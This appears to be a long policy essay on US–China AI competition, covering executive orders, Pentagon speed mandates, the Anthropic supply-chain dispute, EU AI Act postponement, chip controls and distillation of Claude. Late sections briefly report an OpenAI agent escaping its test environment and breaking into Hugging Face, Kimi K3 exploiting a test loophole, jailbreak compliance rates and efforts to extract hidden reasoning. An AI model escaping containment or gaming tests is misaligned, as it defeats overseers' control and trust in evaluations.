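In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful AI models to report their training plans and safety test results to the government. Donald Trump repealed the order a week before investors reacted to DeepSeek's R1 model. His AI adviser, David Sacks, later cited R1 to defend the repeal.

| Date | Event |
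| --- | --- |
| July 2024 | The Republican platform promises to repeal Biden's order |
| January 20, 2025 | Trump repeals it; DeepSeek releases R1 the same day |
| January 23, 2025 | Trump tells officials to change policies that might hold back AI |
| January 27, 2025 | Investors sell American technology shares because of R1 |
| July 23, 2025 | The White House publishes its AI Action Plan, "Winning the Race" |

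Before returning to office, Trump vowed to repeal Biden's AI executive order on day one, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*. Republicans complained in their platform that the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. A broader fear of China may also have contributed, since a national commission on AI had warned in 2021 that the United States would probably lose its lead within a decade unless it acted.

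On January 27, the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss by any company. Trump called DeepSeek's R1 model a "wake-up call", and the investor Marc Andreessen compared it to Sputnik. The alarm came from claims that R1 matched OpenAI's o1 and that DeepSeek had built it for about $5.6 million.

The claim about performance was mostly accurate, since R1 came close to o1 on tests of mathematics and programming, and anyone could download it and check. The claim about cost was misleading. DeepSeek's technical report gave the $5.6 million figure for V3, the model on which R1 was built, and stated that it covered only the final training run at chip rental prices, not earlier research and experiments. Many people nevertheless compared it with American companies' total spending on AI, which covers far more than one training run.

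Dario Amodei wrote that month that V3 roughly matched American models seven to ten months older, and that its cost fitted the existing downward trend. He was also arguing for tighter chip controls, but DeepSeek's caveats support him on the cost. Investors who expected cheap training to shrink the market for chips were wrong. American technology companies raised their spending on data centres that year, and Nvidia's shares recovered within about five months. The measured gap had narrowed, but R1 did not show that China had overtaken the United States.

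### "Winning the Race" and the attempts to block state laws

The AI Action Plan called for cutting "red tape". Arbel and Tokson note that it also called for removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from federal safety frameworks. Deleting a reference to climate change from voluntary guidance seems unlikely to help anyone build AI faster, so that part looks like a separate political aim that the race helped to justify. But the plan also supported testing advanced models for national security risks, and research into how AI systems work and how to control them.

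Repealing Biden's order probably deprived the government of information more than it removed a barrier to dangerous releases, because the order made developers report their test results but did not forbid them to release a model that had done badly. On June 2, 2026, twelve days after he called off the signing ceremony to protect the American lead, Trump signed a milder order that set up a voluntary regime for the most advanced models, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*. Fear of losing the lead therefore delayed the policy by less than two weeks, though it may also have weakened it.

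The campaign to stop states from regulating AI often cited competition with China. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules as part of a budget bill. Arbel and Tokson quote a lobbyist who said that a "fractured, state-by-state system will only slow us down" in a race with China, and advertisements warned against letting China gain the advantage.

The race with China does not by itself support the moratorium on state AI laws. Fifty different rulebooks could well slow companies down, but a single strict federal law would solve that problem as well as no law at all. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. California and New York passed safety laws for frontier developers later that year, and in December Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The president has evidently found the argument about China more persuasive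 than Congress has.

### What lobbying shows about the fear

Responsible Statecraft reported that Meta spent more than $85 million on the American Edge Project, a group that ran advertisements describing AI regulation as "pro-China legislation". It also reported that opponents of a California safety bill mostly used conventional economic arguments about innovation, while the national security argument was especially powerful in Washington. This suggests that lobbyists choose arguments to suit their audience, since a lobbyist who really feared China would have had reason to raise it in California too, where many of the leading developers are based.

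Officials who hear this argument from lobbyists may still believe it and act on it. Andreessen has said that policymakers in Washington who favour regulation change their minds when he brings up China. He invests in technology companies and has an interest in appearing persuasive, but Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, did say that Republicans would not support significant AI regulation because they wanted to preserve American dominance. But his party had opposed regulation of many industries long before anyone worried about Chinese AI, so he might have opposed AI regulation anyway.

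### Hegseth's order to move faster

Hegseth's remark about "imperfect alignment" comes from a January 9, 2026 memo setting out the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race "for the foreseeable future, and therefore speed wins", and that the United States was ahead. The memo does not name China or estimate how close any rival is, though its classified annex might.

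Hegseth's remark about "alignment" is less clear than its critics suggest. Arbel and Tokson add "between humans and AI" in brackets when they quote it. But Hegseth was writing about how quickly the department learns and adopts new tools, and officials also use "alignment" to mean agreement between offices. He may have meant that the department should not wait for everyone to agree. Either way, he ranked delay as the greater danger without giving evidence.

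The deadlines are more specific:

| Requirement | Deadline |
| --- | --- |
| Justify refusing a data request from the Pentagon's AI office | 7 days |
| Deploy the newest commercial AI models | 30 days after public release |
| Put "any lawful use" wording into AI contracts | 180 days after the memo (July 8, 2026) |
| Demonstrate seven priority projects to their first users | Six months after the memo (July 9, 2026) |

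The 30-day deadline leaves the military little time for its own tests unless a company gives it early access. Thirty days may be enough to test a model that summarises documents, but one of the seven projects is about using AI agents in everything from campaign planning to the "kill chain" (the steps from finding a target to striking it), where an error could kill people.

Hegseth listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where the department had to eliminate "blockers". A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any non-statutory requirement, but not the operational testing that Congress requires for major weapons. Managers must also report how fast they deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions, and future funding depends mainly on use and impact. None of the measures Hegseth named counts failures or accidents, so officials will immediately look good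 if they release a tool early but may only look slow if they find a serious fault.

### Fewer testers but more written rules

The largest known cut to military testing came before the memo. In May 2025, Hegseth cut the staff of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation from about 94 people to 46 and ended its contractor support. The office independently checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions. His stated reasons were to remove duplicated work and save money, not fear of a rival, but the cut left fewer people to check AI systems when the pressure for speed grew.

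In September 2026, Hegseth also changed how the military approves defences against drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. Legal reviews of weapons should take no more than 10 days, and a service may not repeat a safety review unless a material change has created a new risk. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a central task force. Making officials explain only their refusals gives them a reason to approve doubtful cases. But reusing another service's test results can save months without reducing safety if the equipment and its use are the same.

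Not every Pentagon rule has become looser. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes instructions, effective September 8, 2026, that require developers to treat AI-written code as unverified and test it as rigorously as other code. A person must also approve any AI-written change that affects safety or security. The instructions present AI as a way to deliver software faster, so the Pentagon evidently sees speed and rigorous testing as compatible in at least some cases.

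No public evidence links these changes to an accident. This is only weak evidence that the changes are harmless, because they are recent and classified failures might never become public.

### Autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Department of Defense last updated in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing, and senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It does not ban such weapons or require a person to approve every strike. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that some senior leaders think the United States may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. This reasoning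 resembles the competitor clauses in company policies.

Trump ordered an update of the directive on June 5, 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He wrote that earlier administrations had slowed the adoption of AI with "undue bureaucracy" while competitors kept deploying it "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". The passage combines a fear of falling behind with something close to a grievance, since it describes rivals as benefiting from their lack of scruples.

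Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes Trump's national security memorandum on AI as a shift from putting caution first to putting speed first. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC accuses the memorandum of paying "lip service" to civil liberties. But Trump also told agencies to test AI for reliability and control, and gave them 120 days to submit standard testing methods.

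The updated directive was due on September 3, 2026, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline. An update need not weaken the policy. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should include the software that selects targets as well as the drone that strikes them, which would bring more systems under the rules.

The military had already changed its guidance on choosing targets in April. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which draws on a Bloomberg report, describes a new doctrine that envisages systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them. The doctrine says that the speed of future war and adversaries' progress in AI might make "completely autonomous systems" necessary, and it also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. The Pentagon replied that its AI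 does not select or strike targets by itself and that a human is always involved in critical decisions. This reply can be consistent with the doctrine because it describes current practice rather than a possible future.

Some members of Congress want a firmer limit. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep human authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*).

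Hegseth is creating an Autonomous Warfare Command, which he wants to begin operating by October 1, 2027. According to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, its planners wrote that he could delegate powers he already has if Congress did not pass the necessary legislation. Hegseth named the project after the Battle of Agincourt, where English longbows defeated a larger French army in 1415, though Vincent notes that France won the war.

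### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth responded that Anthropic had to allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). He had already demanded this of all suppliers in his January memo.

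In February 2026, Trump and Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security and designated it a supply chain risk, a label meant to protect the military from sabotage by foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two laws, and the courts reached different results.

In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled against the government, finding that it had wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticising the government, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing work the contract allowed. In her dissent, Judge Karen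 LeCraft Henderson argued that openly enforcing a restriction is not the kind of risk the law covers.

The rulings are compatible. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that the majority had "no quarrel" with the San Francisco court's conclusions. Officials can have valid legal grounds for a decision and still act out of resentment. Lin's finding is some of the clearest evidence that anger influenced a government decision about AI, although the officials were angry with a supplier, not a foreign rival.

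The Pentagon's wish for control explains the dispute better than fear of falling behind does, because a supplier that can block its software in wartime is a problem whether or not a rival is ahead. By removing Claude, the Pentagon lost access to a leading developer's models just when Hegseth wanted the newest ones within 30 days. Accepting the two limits would have been quicker, unless the military expected to need Claude soon for the uses they prohibited.

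Trump's June memorandum extended this position to other suppliers. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, but can grant exceptions for up to a year. Mondaq thinks this targets companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. Other developers now have a financial reason to drop such limits. However, the appeals court's ruling affects only Pentagon work and does not bar Anthropic from working with the rest of the federal government.

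### China's military and the limit on nuclear weapons

China's 2019 defence white paper also described its armed forces as still lagging far behind the world's leading militaries and facing a growing technological gap. The government expected AI to become central to warfare and treated the lag as a reason to modernise faster. So each side's official documents describe the other as a reason to hurry, as in a security dilemma.

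China has publicly called for people to keep control of weapons that use AI. But the autonomous weapons it has called unacceptable are those that, among other things, nobody can switch off once started, and few militaries would want to build them. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles and found that Chinese defence specialists worried about unreliable AI systems and about their military's ability to use them. These specialists do not make policy, and China publishes little about how it tests weapons, so outsiders cannot tell whether its practice is more or less careful than the United States'.

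The United States and China agreed on one limit in November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country can inspect the other's launch procedures to verify compliance. They may have found the limit easy to accept because letting a machine decide might save only a few minutes, while a mistake could destroy the country that made it.

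Governments have found it harder to agree on limits for ordinary weapons, since a faster system could win a battle. In February 2026, the United States and China declined to endorse a declaration on responsible military AI at a summit in Spain. The Dutch defence minister described the problem there as a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want responsible limits but do not want to be bound by them if their adversaries are not.

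### When delay is the greater risk

Moving slowly can also lead to deaths. The 2021 commission on AI warned that delay would leave the next generation of Americans to face "a 21st century adversary with 20th century tools". Its chair, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, later founded a company that develops AI attack drones for Ukraine, so he had relevant knowledge and a financial interest. The war in Ukraine supports part of the argument. *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (Bego, 2026), a Chatham House paper, describes how cheap drones and commercial technology have changed the battlefield there. A military that waited years to adopt them would be at a serious disadvantage.

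Whether delaying deployment is riskier than going ahead depends on the system. Suppose a base has a 1 percent chance each month of suffering an attack that a new defence would stop. Testing the defence for two more months would expose the base to about a 2 percent chance of such an attack. If the tests would cut the chance of an equally harmful malfunction from 5 percent to 1 percent, the base would be safer waiting. But if the chance of an attack were 3 percent a month, the risk from waiting would be about 6 percent, and the base would be safer using the defence now.

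Hegseth's general rule that delay is worse cannot be right for every system. It is most plausible for defences against an existing threat, where operators can quickly switch off a faulty system, and least plausible for weapons that could kill civilians or start a wider conflict. According to AP, Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, said in 2026 that he could imagine AI determining targets, but only if people were confident that it would direct violence only where they intended.

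A country can also lose time by deploying systems that people do not trust. In *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, Klaassen and McDonald (2026) argue that widespread use of AI matters more than having the best model, and that China may be years ahead in adoption. They cite a survey in which 72 percent of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32 percent in the United States, and recommend rigorous outside testing to earn the public's trust. But they attribute Chinese trust mainly to decades in which technology visibly improved people's lives. Their evidence is therefore stronger for the claim that trust helps adoption than for the claim that safety testing creates trust.

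### The European Union's postponement

In September 2024, the former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi published a report on European competitiveness for the European Commission. He wrote that only four of the world's 50 largest technology companies were European and that American developers had built about 70 percent of the foundational AI models released since 2017. He blamed regulation, a divided market and weak investment. A year later he called for the EU to pause the next stage of its AI Act, the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI.

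Besides fear of lag, the Commission faced pressure from European companies, which had asked for a pause, and from American officials, who had criticised the EU's technology rules. In July 2025, a Commission spokesman ruled out any delay, but in November the Commission proposed one as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The final law took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley, six days before the first of the high-risk duties would have begun.

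| Type of high-risk system | Old date | New date | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stand-alone, such as tools for hiring or credit scoring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 | 16 months |
| Part of a regulated product, such as a medical device | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 | 12 months |

The delay lengths come from Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software. The European Parliament approved the package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

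The Commission's practical reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that companies need these standards to turn the Act's general duties into specific procedures. Their lateness would have been a problem even if Europe had led the world in AI. The Commission had proposed to start the duties earlier if the standards were ready, which suggests that its concern was sincere. Lawmakers instead chose fixed dates, which are easier for companies to plan around but could make the delay longer than necessary.

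More than 100 civil society groups opposed the wider package, calling it the biggest rollback of digital rights in EU history. Critics also say that companies helped cause the delay in AI standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that over half the members of the main European committee on AI standards came from companies or consultancies. This shows that business had influence over the standards, but it does not prove that anyone delayed them deliberately.

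The postponement may also have a lasting effect. Under the AI Act, most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin do not have to comply unless their design changes significantly. A hiring tool first sold in 2027 could therefore go years without meeting duties that would have applied to it under the original timetable.

The delay does little to reduce the lag that Draghi measured, because it mostly affects how companies use AI in sensitive areas, while his figure concerned who builds the most capable models. The EU did not postpone its separate rules for developers of general-purpose models, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* notes that the Act's general start date of August 2, 2026 stayed the same. The same package banned some additional uses of AI and gave the Commission's AI Office more power to enforce the Act, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

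## Grievances over chip controls and copied models

American officials cite China as a reason to move faster on AI, and Chinese officials complain that US export controls on chips are meant to hold China back. American companies and officials complain that Chinese developers copy American models. Each grievance reinforces the other, because Chinese companies that can't get enough chips have more reason to copy, and Americans then cite the copying as a reason for tighter controls.

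### Containment and self-reliance

In October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, citing military uses as the main reason. But three weeks earlier, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in some technologies. In March 2023, Xi Jinping accused Western countries led by the United States of containing and suppressing China. Sullivan's remark gave that accusation some basis, even if the controls also had military reasons.

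China's policy of self-reliance is older than its grievance over chip controls. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), an essay in favour of tighter controls, notes that Beijing launched its Made in China 2025 programme and its national chip investment fund years before the controls began. The controls mainly changed who bought Chinese chips. As long as companies in China could buy Nvidia's best products, they had little reason to choose Huawei's. The Standard's *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet* attributes Huawei's large share of China's $50 billion AI chip market directly to the US controls.

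Beijing later began rejecting American chips, which is harder to explain by perceived lag. In July 2025, Washington let Nvidia resume selling China the H20, a deliberately weakened chip. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said on television that China was not getting even Nvidia's third-best product, and that he wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. The Financial Times reported that some Chinese leaders found his remarks insulting, and that regulators then discouraged companies from buying the H20. Semafor's *China tech companies tout AI chip advancements* (2025) reported that Beijing banned certain Nvidia chips in September, and that Huawei announced long-term plans for faster chips a day later.

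This looks like resentment, because a country short of computing power would normally buy whatever chips it could. But Beijing also had practical motives, since Huawei needed customers and Chinese regulators had said they were worried about hidden security flaws in the H20.

Chinese executives have talked more openly than officials about the chip shortage. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. In June 2025, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, suggested that the company's chips were still a generation behind, but dismissed fears that the controls would hold it back (Fortune, 2025). Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, said in September 2026 that Huawei could not make enough AI equipment to meet Chinese demand. The Hong Kong newspaper 信報's report *AI危機丨華為:中國發展水平不足以遭遇類似美國前沿風險* adds that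 he said China must pursue self-sufficiency in chips, and believed that Huawei's AI chips now outsold Nvidia's in China.

### Slower progress and faster substitution

Outselling Nvidia in China still leaves Chinese companies far behind American ones in computing power. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, cites an estimate that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Huawei's output could still grow over that period. If it rose by half while Nvidia's tripled, the ratio would fall from 4 to 2 percent.

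Chinese companies made up for part of the shortage by renting chips in other countries, because the controls covered sales but largely allowed remote use. In November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved to stop this, saying it aimed to prevent companies from circumventing existing restrictions (BIS, 2026). Exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world that gives a Chinese-owned company more than a set amount of computing power, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. By comparison, DeepSeek used 2,048 similar chips to train V3.

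The new rule seems likely to slow Chinese developers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters story, cites people familiar with two companies' plans. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November, but could now delay it until 2027. One source blamed the missed date partly on American defences against distillation.

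These are anonymous forecasts, and a company that is late has a reason to blame Washington. But executives who admit to a shortage risk alarming their investors, so they are more believable than the officials and state media who call the controls futile. Anthropic suspects those officials hope to influence American policy.

The shortage has also encouraged companies to build more efficient models. In the same week as the Reuters story, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which it says matches models roughly three or four times its size because of a new design. Anthropic argues that such advances cannot make up for the missing chips, because finding better methods also takes chips, to run many experiments. Just Security attributes China's apparent efficiency gains partly to its developers harvesting the outputs of American models. So the controls have probably slowed Chinese AI and sped up the switch to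 Chinese chips, but the switch has not yet made up for the slowdown.

### Copying by the million

After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI said it was reviewing evidence that DeepSeek "may have improperly distilled" its models. In February 2026, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories, according to Liu's *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (2026). Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) put the number of exchanges by three Chinese developers at 16 million. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

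Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports much larger numbers. The daily averages below are calculated from its totals.

| Company | Exchanges in February report | Exchanges in September report | Period of September count | Average per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
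| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Z.AI | Not named | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Not named | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No new count | | |

Anthropic's complaints do not seem to have deterred Alibaba. In a letter to two senators on June 10, Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges by Alibaba up to June 5, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026). If Anthropic counted the same way in September, more than 120 million exchanges came after June 5, though some of these may be older traffic that it discovered later.

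The companies mostly wanted Claude's *reasoning traces*, the steps a model writes out before it answers, because a weaker model can learn more from those steps than from the answer alone. Anthropic says Alibaba added the same instruction to each request to make Claude write out its reasoning. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and saved the results for training. Moonshot's customers thought they were using its Kimi model.

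Outsiders cannot check most of this because Anthropic holds the account records. The number of exchanges also does not show how much a model improved. OpenAI and Google have made similar complaints. On September 8, 2026, American security agencies including the FBI and the National Security Agency named six Chinese companies in a public warning, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). But the agencies may have relied partly on the American companies' data.

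### Theft or a double standard

The accused companies have said little in public. When Liu wrote in February, DeepSeek had not commented on OpenAI's charge. In July, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of stealing American technology, and a State Department official called the alleged theft a "heist". *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes a Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, who joked in reply that the company must have trained Kimi K3 in 15 days, the time between the public releases of Anthropic's Fable 5 model and K3.

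Xian's joke fairly answers the charge about Fable 5 but not the wider charge. According to Anthropic's September account, most of the customer requests that Moonshot forwarded went to Opus, a different line of models.

A day after the agencies' warning, China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington punished Chinese companies. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that the ministry also accused the United States of seeking a monopoly over computing power. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes a former research head at the Chinese developer SenseTime, who accused Anthropic of trying to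 "kick away the ladder".

The charge of a double standard has some merit. Fortune (2026) notes that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion in 2025 to settle a lawsuit by authors who said it had downloaded pirated books to train its models. Shen also cites several experts who pointed out that a model's output is not copyrighted, which makes "theft" a doubtful word for distillation. But Anthropic accepts that distillation itself is legitimate. It objects to fake accounts, stolen payment cards and broken terms of service, which its own past copyright violation would not excuse.

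Anthropic also refuses to sell Claude in China, so a Chinese developer could not have bought access openly. In Anthropic's view, this makes the fake accounts worse, because they evade a restriction it imposed for national security. Someone who thinks the restriction is unfair may see evading it as justified.

Washington's response grew with the accusations. *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that export controls still did not cover distillation in June. By November, the government had restricted overseas computing and blacklisted a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba. It cited a risk that the subsidiary and six other firms would divert chips, but described no specific violation by the subsidiary, according to Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*. Alibaba called the listing "erroneous" and said the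 subsidiary had never diverted restricted chips, according to Bloomberg's *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions*. Blacklisting a company before it breaks the rules may prevent a violation, but it will also seem unfair to any company that has obeyed them.

### Hidden reasoning and restricted access

American developers have made their models harder to copy. ChinaTalk reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect attempts to extract it. Anthropic now shows Claude's users a summary of the reasoning instead, and it can require customers it finds suspicious to prove their identity. Anthropic says early evidence suggests these measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent.

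OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 percent to under 1 percent. But neither company can hide everything, because a customer who uses a model to write software still sees the code and each action the model takes, and a rival can train on those.

Some of these defences also improve safety. Anthropic says Z.AI gave up trying to copy Fable's hacking abilities because the model's safeguards got in the way. Z.AI's staff then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, which they judged to have weaker safeguards. A developer that wants to stop rivals copying its models therefore has a commercial reason to strengthen its safeguards against misuse.

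Secrecy can also make outside review harder. When companies hide reasoning traces from distillers, independent researchers who study how a model reached an answer lose them too. According to Chen and Li, the Financial Times reported in September that Anthropic had declined to give Britain's AI Security Institute its latest model for testing before release. Some British officials feared that companies were going along with American protectionism. Distillation may not have been the reason, but if the officials were right, a dispute with China reduced safety testing by an American ally.

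### Safety practice at Chinese developers

Anthropic says that as of 2025 only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. It also cites a US government test in which, when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models.

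Anthropic competes with these companies, and the agency that ran the test belongs to a government that wants American models to win. But the results fit the AI Safety Index, in which DeepSeek, Z.AI and Alibaba all failed on risk assessment. Neither source would include unpublished tests, so the evidence is better on what Chinese developers disclose than on what they do.

Distillation could be part of the reason for weak safeguards. Anthropic argues that a copied model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. However, a developer can add its own, so weak safeguards may reflect its priorities more than the source of its training data. Many Chinese developers also let anyone download their models, and users can then remove any safeguards.

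Chinese regulators are less relaxed than these results might suggest. The Standard reports that they already require security assessments and are drafting a mandatory standard for AI agents. In September 2026, China also released a policy document, the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0. Its drafters describe a "self-accelerating trend" in AI and call for vigilance about whether the technology could exceed human control, Thorbecke reports in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*. The warning suggests that Beijing does not ignore such risks, though publishing it does not make companies test for them.

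### Whether being behind makes risk look remote

That same month, Xu suggested that Chinese developers might be too far behind to notice the dangers worrying American companies. He said they "may need to speed up their pace" until they "could also feel the risks", and added that China had to balance development against risk. Stan (2026), in *‘Speed up their pace’*, reports that an Oxford researcher agreed with his premise.

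Xu could be right that weaker models are less dangerous. But developers may also not notice a risk because they haven't looked for it, which is plausible given how few tests have been published. Thorbecke cites the American firm Frontier Security, which says Moonshot's Kimi K3 exploited a loophole in its test environment. She also cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who argues that China is closer to self-improving AI than many in the West realise, and that they miss this partly because Chinese researchers use different terms for it.

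Even if the risks are still remote, speeding up is a poor way to learn about them. In Choi and colleagues' model, a follower learns about its own product by watching the leader's. Chinese companies could similarly learn from American accidents, such as the one in July 2026 when an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. DeepSeek's researchers seem to have a similar worry, since a recent paper that Liang co-wrote warns that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy".

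Xu's remark is weak evidence about Chinese developers in general, because Huawei sells the equipment they would need to go faster, though it already has more orders than it can fill. The remark does show how lag can lead people to treat a warning as a reason to speed up.

### What grievance adds to lag

Most of the responses on both sides would make sense without any feeling of unfairness.

| Response | Would lag or self-interest explain it? | What grievance may add |
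| --- | --- | --- |
| China subsidises its own chips | Yes; the policy began before the controls | Public support and urgency |
| Chinese companies rent chips abroad and distil American models | Yes; both save time and money | An excuse for breaking the rules |
| Beijing discourages purchases of Nvidia chips | Partly; it helps Huawei but deepens the shortage | A reason to accept the cost |
| American developers hide their models' reasoning | Yes; any company would protect its product | Support from the government |
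| Beijing dismisses some American safety warnings as "fearmongering" | Partly; a country that is behind may see less danger | Suspicion that the warning is a trick |

A Chinese company that lost its chips in an earthquake would look for substitutes just as urgently, so the search for substitutes doesn't show that a company feels wronged by its supplier. The reaction to Lutnick's remarks is the best evidence here that an insult mattered, because Beijing turned against a chip that Washington had just agreed to sell. That evidence comes from one newspaper's account of private discussions.

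Grievance may therefore do more to reduce trust than to increase speed, which could still affect safety. If Chinese developers suspect that Americans exaggerate dangers to hold them back, they may ignore a true warning. American companies that regard Chinese developers as thieves will be reluctant to share safety methods that reveal how their models work.

### Firmness or a spiral

Supporters of the controls can point out that computing power is the one thing China clearly lacks. In Anthropic's account, Chinese laboratories have talented researchers, plenty of data and cheap energy, but stay close only by exploiting loopholes and copying. Stopping both could give democracies a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic expects this lead to help safety, because companies and governments in a close race would feel pressure to skip precautions. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a wider gap also lets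 the leader be more careful. The delays at Z.AI and Moonshot suggest that the controls can widen the gap.

A lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses it to work on safety. Anthropic promises in its own policy to delay if it has a clear lead, but the American government has argued for moving quickly to protect the country's lead. Anthropic would also gain customers if its Chinese rivals fell behind.

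Critics can answer that each round of controls has produced the behaviour used to justify the next. Chinese companies that could not buy enough chips rented them abroad and copied American models. Anthropic then argued that the copying reinforced "the rationale for export controls", and Washington restricted renting. A Chinese analyst quoted by Global Times describes the United States as continually "patching" its controls. This pattern resembles Jervis's spiral model, in which a state that meets resistance concludes that it was too mild. The controls could also reduce Washington's influence in the long run, because once China makes enough of its own chips, it would lose nothing from the next restriction.

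The spiral of grievances has limits. China wanted its own chip industry before 2022, and distillation would still have been cheap for developers with plenty of chips. The two governments also agreed to hold talks on AI after Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, according to PBS, and they set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Thorbecke doubts the channel will be enough, because Beijing declined a Pentagon call on a crisis line during the 2023 spy-balloon dispute.

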